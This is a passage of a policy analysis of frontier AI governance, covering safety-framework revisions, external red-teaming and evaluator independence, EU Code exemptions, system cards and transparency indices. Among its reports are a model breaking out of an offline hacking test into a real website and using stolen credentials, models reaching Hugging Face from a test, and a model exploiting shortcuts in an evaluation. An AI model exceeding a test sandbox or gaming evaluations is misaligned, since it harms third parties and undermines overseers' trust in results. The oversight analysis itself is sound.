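SB 53 cannot have caused the change, because the governor signed it five months later. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 and now uses to comply with the law, is just as permissive. It states that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". Critics of enforceable frameworks expected weak wording like this, although OpenAI had adopted it first in its voluntary policy.

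### Adaptation or weakening?

A revision can weaken a safety commitment and still be a sensible correction. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six. It reported that it had finished its latest round three days late because staff had used the extra time to improve the tests, and that the longer interval would avoid rushed work. The change may well have produced better evaluations, but it also let a model develop for twice as long between them.

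Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart when a company gives no reasons. They add that a change in wording may not reflect a change in practice. A company might even strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying the public document. OpenAI's continued cooperation with government testers at least partly fits this argument.

A company's stated reasons for a revision help readers assess it, but they do not settle whether it was justified. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concluded that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. It also raised the concern that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Six weeks later, Meta loosened its rule on releasing high-risk models. Nothing in Meta's changelog suggests that it was copying Anthropic. The practical difference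 may also be small, because Meta's old rule already allowed for reducing the risk to a moderate level.

A revision can also improve a document while making it less binding. One commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found OpenAI's 2025 version more sensibly structured and much better on misaligned models used inside the company. But it said the document "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify how certain OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

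The most useful evidence about a revision is what the company does afterward. If Anthropic's longer interval between evaluations made them more thorough, its later reports should show this. If a company drops a promise as unnecessary and then stops doing what it had promised, there is a much stronger case that the revision weakened the framework. Outsiders can check this only if they know which promises changed.

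### Should companies have to list every change?

Zhu proposes that the law require a developer to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Such a list would show what the company revised, which a justification may not. Under the current rules, Bramble could justify a new version by writing that it had "updated testing procedures to reflect experience", and readers would not learn that outside testing had become optional.

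Producing the list would take little work, because a company already has both texts, and the list for an ordinary update would be short. Zhu traced Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline marked all five, but the two written summaries that accompanied it omitted at least part of two of them.

That small revision also shows a weakness in the proposal. Anthropic described its two main edits as clarifications that did not significantly change the policy's substance, and the rest as smaller edits for style and clarity, but Zhu coded four weakenings and one addition. If the law required companies to list only the changes they considered material, Anthropic might in good faith have listed none. A redline does not depend on the company's judgement, but it doesn't show which edits matter or whether they strengthen or weaken the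 policy. Requiring both would be better than requiring either alone, since readers could use the redline to check the list for omissions.

Readers also need the earlier versions of a framework to see what a revision changed. The changelog in Anthropic's compliance framework covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them. According to the March 2026 entry, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Outsiders cannot check whether those tiers became stricter or looser, even though the compliance framework is the document that California can enforce. Requiring developers to keep every past version online would fix this at almost no cost.

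Deciding which documents the duty should cover is harder. Anthropic and OpenAI comply with SB 53 through frameworks separate from their voluntary safety policies, and OpenAI (2026) still calls its voluntary Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In its legal framework, OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. Neither SB 53 nor a listing duty attached to it would clearly cover the voluntary policies, where Zhu found the removed pause commitment and the weaker access clause. Legislators could extend the duty to any safety policy that a large developer publishes, but companies might then publish less. In the EU, the AI Office already receives signatories' unredacted frameworks and could compare successive versions without waiting for a new law.

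## How external red-teamers and evaluators are chosen

According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI will arrange them "when available and feasible". The developer therefore normally decides whether a model needs an outside test. It usually also picks the testers, decides what access they get and reviews what they publish. Of the government instruments in force, the EU's Code of Practice limits these choices the most.

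### From a list of risks to a list of people

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe how the company organises a campaign:

1. Staff choose what to test by asking who might use the model to harm whom. They consider early test results, past problems and expected uses.
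2. They choose testers who know those areas.
3. They decide which version of the model the testers will use.
4. They give instructions. Testers looking for unknown risks may explore freely, while others receive set topics and a format for reporting.
5. They turn the testers' prompts into automated tests that they can run on later models.

Company staff usually set the first testing priorities because they see the model first, though testers can add others. These priorities largely determine whom the company invites. For GPT-4, OpenAI wanted people who knew natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk of models seeking power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and biased depictions of people. It also considers testers' languages, location, age and gender. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers who together spoke 45 languages and had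 backgrounds in 29 countries, as it reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

Some testers can also nominate themselves. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI invited safety and security researchers to apply to test its next models. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in research or business. A security firm that tests a model in June, for example, can start adapting its products before its competitors have seen the model.

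Developers apply stricter criteria to specialist organisations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes Forum members' practices, calls for rigorous methods, expertise in the relevant risk and proof that the assessor can protect sensitive information. Few organisations meet all these conditions. The Forum considers outside assessment most valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold, when its safeguards are new, or when a test needs specialised or classified knowledge.

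The developer also chooses whether outsiders will test the model with their own methods, check the developer's methods, or add expertise to an internal test. If Bramble 4 is close to its biological threshold, Bramble could hire a biosecurity group to design new experiments or only to review the ones Bramble's staff designed. The review would cost less, but the Forum accepts that reviewing a method cannot catch mistakes made while running the test.

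A developer can have good reasons to ask outsiders to review its tests rather than run their own. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, could become if someone deliberately retrained it for harm. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major labs had the infrastructure to run such experiments, so the company ran them itself and asked outsiders to review them.

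### Access, time and pay

Ahmad and colleagues compare the versions of a model that a tester might receive. A version without safety measures, like the one UK AISI asks for, can be tested early but may be hard to use and unlike the final product. A nearly finished version is better for testing safeguards. Only the released product has every safeguard, but by then the public is already using it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares what developers allowed in practice and relies heavily on the developers' own survey answers.

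| Developer and model | Outside evaluators | Longest access before release | Deepest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Not given | Pre-release snapshots | After company review, with possible redactions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named, including METR and both government institutes | More than two weeks, up to three | A version without refusal training or filters | Approval needed for pre-release work, but not for independent tests of the released model |
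| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | More than three weeks, up to five | Safety filters off | Not given |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | More than five weeks | A version without refusal training or filters | After company review, with possible redactions |

The institute found no mention of such testing for Meta's Llama 4. xAI reported the longest access, but because it didn't name its evaluators, outsiders can't ask them whether they had enough time or what they found. OpenAI named many more evaluators, but they finished testing GPT-5 only after the company had deployed it widely among its own staff. That order makes sense if the main danger comes from the public, but less sense if the model could cause harm inside the company.

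Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators for their time. OpenAI offers to pay all of its third-party assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. OpenAI promises that payment never depends on the results. That removes the most direct incentive to write a favourable report, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again may still hesitate to embarrass its client.

### Who controls publication

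OpenAI reviews and approves publications from third-party assessments, and says it does so to protect confidential information and check facts. Contract excerpts it released in November 2025 require evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research from their work. Results from "non-public models", which include any snapshot not publicly available on the planned publication date, are confidential. Another excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

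Suppose Bramble uses terms similar to those OpenAI described to the Future of Life Institute. In June, an evaluator finds that an early snapshot of Bramble 4 can plan a serious cyberattack. Bramble changes the model and releases the new version in July. The evaluator could test the July version and publish the results without approval. But the June finding would stay confidential until Bramble agreed to publication or the two years ran out, because it concerns a snapshot Bramble never released.

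OpenAI has approved substantial reports under this system, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has refused others or whether evaluators have decided not to write some. OpenAI also makes the final decision on which parts of an evaluator's report appear in its system cards.

### Developers' advice on how to test

Developers also influence evaluators' methods. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) focuses on the "harness", the software that gives a model tools, tracks its work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI asks outsiders who test its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. A simpler harness could make the model look less capable than it is for ordinary users.

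Test results also depend on how many tokens (small pieces of text) the model is allowed to process. When UK AISI raised the limit in a cyber evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as the result at that token limit, not as the most the model can do. It also wants evaluators to report what claim they tested, which tools and safeguards the model had, how much effort they allowed, and how they checked for errors.

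METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 shows how much those checks can change a result. METR measures how long a task a model can complete with a given reliability, based on the time the task takes a human. Its estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut.

Following OpenAI's advice could therefore make a model look more or less capable, so the advice does not seem designed simply to produce reassuring results. It is still better for evaluators to choose their own methods and treat the Codex run as one comparison, because a developer that designs the test can pass its blind spots on to the evaluators.

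### Do developers give government policy as a reason?

As background, Ahmad and colleagues quote the definition of red-teaming in Executive Order 14110 and mention that the order told NIST to write guidelines. The reasons they give for using outsiders are to find new risks, test safeguards, gain expertise and reduce conflicts of interest. OpenAI also began using outside red-teamers more than a year before the White House pledge of July 2023, so neither the pledge nor the order can have started the practice.

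OpenAI's November 2025 account doesn't cite any government policy or law as a reason either. It mentions the British and American testing institutes as partners, alongside private evaluators. In the May 2026 guidance, OpenAI says it hopes to influence governments by informing national and international evaluation standards. Ahmad and colleagues similarly expected NIST's guidelines to draw partly on methods that OpenAI and other labs had developed.

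These accounts are weak evidence that governments had no effect. A company may prefer to present outside testing as its own idea, and a rule can change an evaluator's contract without the company mentioning it in a blog post. OpenAI had signed the Code by then and would have had to take the Code's rules on evaluators into account. The Code also affects how outsiders judge companies, since the Future of Life Institute used the Code's provisions on evaluators as the standard for its comparison.

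### What the Code requires

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to testing the models internally. An evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk being evaluated, experience in testing models and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs access to them.

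An evaluator is "independent" if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and the company does not control its conclusions. The definition doesn't mention fees. An evaluator that earns 2% of its income from Bramble is probably not financially dependent on it and one that earns 80% probably is, but the Code doesn't set a threshold. Its provisions on external evaluators also don't give them a right to publish.

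Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' permission.

The Code gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. Bramble gave outsiders two weeks for Bramble 4. OpenAI's longest access for GPT-5 was also shorter than the Code's example, while Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been long enough. The Commission could not yet enforce these rules in 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of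 Practice*.

A signatory can go without an outside evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Companies might use this exemption fairly often because so few organisations are qualified.

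### Two releases under the exemption

A company can use a model as a reference if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. A later model qualifies once it has completed the full risk assessment, the company has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report. The company must also know the model well and have no other good reason to think it unsafe.

A new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question:

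- The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
- On relevant benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No other known difference, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, is likely to increase the risk materially.

Suppose Bramble 4 has been through the full process and Bramble plans two new releases. Bramble 4 Mini is a smaller, cheaper model with the same safeguards. Bramble 4 Agent has extra training in programming and can operate a computer for days at a time.

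| | Bramble 4 (reference) | Bramble 4 Mini | Bramble 4 Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology benchmark | 62 | 51 | 62 |
| Cyber benchmark | 48 | 40 | 63 |
| New ways to cause harm | Not applicable | None foreseen | Long cyberattacks without human help |
| Outside evaluation for biological risk | Completed | Exempt | Possibly exempt |
| Outside evaluation for cyber risk | Completed | Exempt | Required |

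Mini can launch without outside evaluators if it also passes the comparison for loss of control and harmful manipulation. Agent fails the comparison on cyber risk because its score is much higher and its new tools make different attacks possible. It probably fails on loss of control too, since it can act alone for longer. Its biology score has not changed, but Bramble would still have to consider whether an agent that can work for days might help with a weapon in new ways. Running a public call for evaluators and then giving them 20 business days would take Bramble eight weeks.

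The exemption saves scarce evaluators for models that may pose new risks. It also guards against gradual drift, because a reference model must have completed the full assessment. Mini has not, so Bramble cannot use it as the reference for another model, and that model as the reference for the next. If Bramble 4 later proved unsafe, Bramble would have six months to find another reference for Mini or put Mini through the process it had skipped.

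The main weakness is that the developer makes the comparison itself. Bramble would choose the benchmarks, run them and decide whether a difference was negligible. The AI Office can ask for records of key decisions, but a developer does not have to publish a summary report for an exempt model, so the public may not learn that the developer used the exemption.

### Who does the testing, and who funds them

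*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. About 166 came from elsewhere, or roughly two per card.

Different developers used the same outside evaluators, and some of these evaluators received money from developers they helped to evaluate. Most of the evaluators' funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The funding was more concentrated than random allocation would produce, and the difference was statistically significant.

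Staff can test a model repeatedly during training, long before outsiders see it, so a high internal share is not necessarily a bad sign. The count gives a short automated test the same weight as a month of expert red-teaming. It covers only what developers, evaluators and funders disclose, so it could miss confidential government tests and undisclosed payments.

Recurring evaluators gain experience and can compare one company's models with another's. But if two or three funders withdrew, or one evaluator's method had a flaw, several developers' system cards would be weakened at once. A developer could also name three respected evaluators without readers realising that the same foundation funded all three.

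### Why refusing payment is not enough

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers largely control what outsiders test, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. An evaluator that declines a fee avoids one conflict of interest but, like the government institutes, still depends on the developer for access. That dependence may be a stronger reason for caution than a fee, because a charity can replace lost income but cannot provide access to Bramble 5.

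According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their work, covering access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should withdraw over a conflict of interest. Such standards would help an evaluator refuse bad terms, particularly if its competitors refused them too. With no obligation to use an evaluator, however, a developer could do without one.

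### The developers' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum argues that assessors should receive only the minimum information they need, because wider access could expose training data or model weights. OpenAI had another reason for caution in July 2026, when a setup error gave models internet access during a hacking test run by Irregular that was supposed to be offline. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. OpenAI reported the following month that one model had broken into the real site and used credentials it found there. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope, isolation and monitoring of outside tests.

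This incident is a better argument for strict security around dangerous tests than for keeping outsiders away. In the same month, OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from a test that the company was running itself. Evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) finds that current methods are particularly poor at protecting evaluators' privacy.

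The access an evaluator needs also depends on what it is testing for. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to perform three kinds of audit and varied their access to a model's internals, number of queries and computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when measuring unfair treatment of two groups. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for another. Access to one internal layer mattered most for detecting lies by language models, and further layers added little.

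A company with a good reason to withhold its model's internals could therefore sometimes allow more queries instead. But the first two experiments used small, purpose-built models, so they are only a rough guide to auditing a frontier model. Detecting a swapped answer also matters most when a developer is dishonest, and such a developer would have the strongest motive to refuse the access needed.

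### Assurance levels, embedded evaluators and pooled money

One remedy is to make clear how much an audit can establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors mostly examine particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they get more confidential information and a broader view of the company. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

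The levels would stop a company from presenting a two-week model test as proof that its whole safety programme works. They would not make the auditor independent, so Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They recommend standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Several of these researchers work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might gain business from this system, though that does not make the safeguards less sensible.

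Embedded assessments would give outsiders more access. Charnock and colleagues propose access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's, usually in the company's offices. This partly answers the security objection, because the most sensitive material never has to leave the building. However, assessors may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, so a company might supervise them or restrict what they take away.

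In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The three researchers worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the researchers' report.

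The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Under their proposal, the company could redact sensitive facts but not findings it disliked, and the evaluators would tell readers if a redaction affected their conclusions. But Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators who work inside companies, at the companies' invitation, will come to serve developers' needs more than the public's.

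A third approach is to pay evaluators from a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies finance such a fund, and cites the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning about financial dependence. If Bramble paid into the fund and an independent board chose the evaluator for Bramble 4, that evaluator could publish unfavorable findings without risking its next contract. By contrast, developers hire their own auditors under Illinois's audit law and the White House accord of September 2026.

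Governments could also fund evaluators. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* considers grants to third parties and government work with contractors, among other arrangements. Grants would free evaluators from depending on the companies, but might tie them to the priorities of the government in office. States have also started to decide who counts as a qualified evaluator. In May 2026, Connecticut passed a law for a pilot in which the state can select up to five verification organisations to assess AI systems against its standards.

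Even with a pooled fund or a state licence, Bramble could refuse evaluators access unless a law or an enforceable agreement required the company to grant it. Embedded assessment gives evaluators deep access but does not settle who pays them or who can end their contract. The two approaches would work better together, with an independent body choosing and paying the evaluators and a binding rule requiring the company to let them in.

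## What system cards and model reports disclose

Few people test a model before its release, so almost everyone else depends on what its developer writes about it. A large developer that releases a powerful model in California and the EU may now have to describe it in a system card, a transparency report under SB 53, and a model report for the EU's AI Office. The system card can also serve as the transparency report. The model report contains far more information, but the public may see only a summary of it.

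### Three documents for one release

| | System card | SB 53 transparency report | EU model report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to write it | Nobody, by law | Every frontier developer, with extra content from large ones | Signatories of the Code's safety chapter |
| Main contents | The company's choice | Basic facts about the model; from large developers, summaries of risk assessments and their results | The case for accepting the model's risks, with the evaluations and safeguards behind it |
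| When it is due | The company's choice | Before or at deployment | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Who reads it | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| What the company may withhold | Whatever it likes, short of misleading people | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Only what national security law requires |

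California requires every frontier developer to publish a new model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and anything else they did to follow their safety framework. A company that redacts something must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

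A summary can be very short. Bramble might write that it had assessed Bramble 4 for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, that the model had reached no threshold, and that an outside group had helped with the biology tests. If true, this would probably cover much of what the law requires on risk.

The duty begins when a company deploys a model. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use. A model that only Bramble's own staff use needs no public report, and the summaries of internal risks that Bramble sends to the state are exempt from public records requests.

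The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a signatory's model report to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and to describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. The signatory must provide all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

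Signatories have to update the report if something undermines their justification, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. For their most capable models, they generally have to update it every six months anyway. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and signatories can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

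A separate chapter of the Code, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), covers more routine technical documentation. Companies give this to the AI Office on request and share the relevant parts with businesses that build on the model. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing it.

### Google's late documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Before either set of rules applied, companies had wide discretion over what they disclosed, as Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental in 2025 showed. According to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, Google made the model available to anyone for free on 25 March and published nothing about safety testing. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini said there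 was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental".

Critics thought Google had broken promises to several governments. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, point to three:

- In the White House pledge of July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art.
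- In October 2023 it had committed to a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies, which calls for public reporting of advanced systems' capabilities and limitations.
- At Seoul in May 2024 it had promised to be open about how it carried out its safety commitments, and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments helped to assess its models. It did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American testing institute had evaluated this one.

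Google published its six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* on 16 April 2025. In it, the company said it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, with the next to follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card's information on safety evaluations "meager".

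Other experts objected that the card did not mention Google's safety framework. Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) cites Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, who argued that the card gave too little information to verify Google's public commitments. Thomas Woodside, another critic, pointed out that Google had last published results of dangerous capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

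The longer report appeared in late June. In August a group of British lawmakers accused Google of a "breach of trust". The company replied that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

None of the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote sets a deadline, so the wording gives Google's defence some support. Its description of the release as experimental is less convincing, because anyone could use the model and Google was promoting it as its most capable yet. The public was exposed to any risks it had for three weeks before seeing even a short card. Google named a government evaluator as an outside tester only five months after the release.

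The dispute would probably go differently under the newer rules. SB 53 has no exception for experimental releases. It does exclude giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation, but Google could hardly have described free public access that way. If the model's training had passed California's computing threshold, SB 53 would have required a report by 25 March. The April card came 16 business days after the release, one more than the Code's maximum delay, and the Code would also have required an interim report. The AI Office, not the public, would have received both of the Code's reports.

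Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes similar cases at OpenAI, which published the card for its Deep Research product weeks after launch, and Meta, which released no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

### OpenAI's cards for GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its *GPT-4 System Card* in March 2023, four months before the White House pledge. It covered false statements, harmful content, bias, disinformation, weapons, privacy, cyberattacks, economic effects and overreliance on the model. More than 50 outside experts helped test the model. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, did a preliminary check of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, and found it ineffective at this.

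OpenAI's card therefore already contained most of what companies would have to report under the pledge.

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its safety documentation had changed in at least two important ways.

For GPT-4, OpenAI described what experts had found about weapons and hacking, but it had no published threshold at which a result would trigger stronger safeguards. It later rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber abilities under its Preparedness Framework. Reporting this rating matches SB 53, which requires large developers to summarise the results of assessments under their frameworks. But OpenAI had introduced its thresholds in December 2023, before the Seoul commitments and long before SB 53, so the law made an existing reporting practice mandatory.

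**Tests of how the model behaves at work.** The early check on GPT-4 tested what the model could do on its own. In the Astra card, OpenAI also compared how often Astra and its predecessor misbehaved in a large simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work. This comparison partly matches SB 53, which covers the risk that a model will evade its developer's control, but the law doesn't require a test of this size or a comparison with an older model. OpenAI also had its own reason to run the test, because its staff use these models to write code.

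OpenAI also corrected the Astra card after publishing it. SB 53 does not require companies to log such corrections. The Code requires a changelog for updates to the model report, but the changelog goes to the AI Office.

The evidence for these links is that the subjects and dates match. OpenAI attributes its Frontier Governance Framework to California's law, but the ratings in its system cards come from its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

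In 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training compute from the technical report that accompanied the model's system card, citing competition and safety. Two years later, in the main independent measure of AI companies' openness, OpenAI scored zero for disclosure of the o3 model's basic properties and the computing power behind it, and one point out of 12 for disclosure of how it acquired training data.

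### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their flagship models. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it publishes enough information, so a high score reflects openness rather than safety. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

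| Edition | Companies | Source of information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' searches | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from all 14 companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, searches for the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

Scores rose in 2024 largely because the index changed how it collected information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same indicators but asked companies to report on each one. On average, companies supplied information on 16.6 indicators that they had never made public. Some of it was easy to provide, such as a statement that a company had used no human labour to create training data. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs gained 50 points, while OpenAI gained one.

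The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the criteria. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 and revised the rest. It also raised the standard for several points. For example, a company could previously earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

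The group of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new and averaged about 22 points. The other nine averaged 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the apparent fall.

Whether a company submits a report matters at least as much. The seven companies that submitted reports in 2025 averaged 54, only four points below the 2024 average, when every company submitted one. The six that did not averaged 25. Part of that gap may come from information the researchers' search missed, although they sent all the companies their draft scores and let them respond. Part of it is probably real, since a company that has stopped answering questions has become less open. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic's score fell five points and Mistral's fell 37.

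Some companies did disclose less. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and even AI21 Labs, which came third, stopped publishing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions it had reported a year earlier. But these cases do not show that the industry became 17 points less transparent.

The index so far provides little evidence about the effect of laws. Companies that signed the EU's Code scored 11 points higher on average than non-signatories, but removing one signatory, IBM, would cut the gap to about four. Wan and colleagues believe the Code came too late to affect the amount of information they measured. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the Code. The December 2025 edition came out weeks before SB 53 took effect, and the press still treated it as the latest in October 2026 (for example, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026).

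### Why a longer card can still be hard to check

Suppose Bramble sets its biological threshold at 50% success on a set of laboratory planning tasks. In its system card, Bramble reports that Bramble 4 succeeded on 20% of them and is therefore below the threshold. The card also includes ten pages on the history of biological weapons, the design of the tasks and the experts who wrote them.

A reader still needs to know how many attempts the model had. If 20% is its chance of success on each task in one attempt, and every attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is:

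1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The same model would then pass the threshold comfortably. A real attacker could try more than once, so the number of attempts might matter more than all ten added pages.

Some developers publish details of how they test their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Anthropic had reported some weapons-related results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 based on five attempts, and had varied the amount of text the model could process in cyber tests. Readers would also want to know whether the safeguards were on, how well human experts did on the same tasks, and whether the test questions had appeared in the training data. A model that has seen the questions may score well without having the ability being tested, and a model that has seen examples of safe answers may look safer than it is.

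Wan and colleagues found that companies publish results much more readily than the means of checking them:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's capabilities | 12 |
| Tests of its risks, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
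| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |
| How far the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |

Commercial incentives explain much of this. Good capability results help sell a model, while a detailed account of its risks could help someone sue the company. Ongoing copyright cases also give developers a reason to say little about training data, even though outsiders need that information to interpret test scores. Describing company processes adds little legal risk, so cards can get longer without including these details.

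Different companies also use different tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that frontier developers rarely report results on the standard benchmarks for responsible AI. A reader who sees a score of 20% in Bramble's card and 35% in a rival's may be unable to tell which model is more dangerous.

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. The exact prompts from a biological weapons test could help an attacker, and published test questions are more likely to end up in the next model's training data. But companies can overestimate how much they need to hide. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 White House signatories published nothing about how they protected model weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed enough about this protection to earn the point for it, partly because the researchers had asked. Wan and colleagues think disclosure at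 this level does little or no harm to security.

Publishing the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards and the human experts' score would seldom help an attacker either, and would take only a few lines. SB 53 does not specifically require any of the three, because large developers only have to summarise their assessments and results. The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office this kind of detail, along with the random samples. Those samples would let officials see whether the model had failed a task or refused to attempt it.

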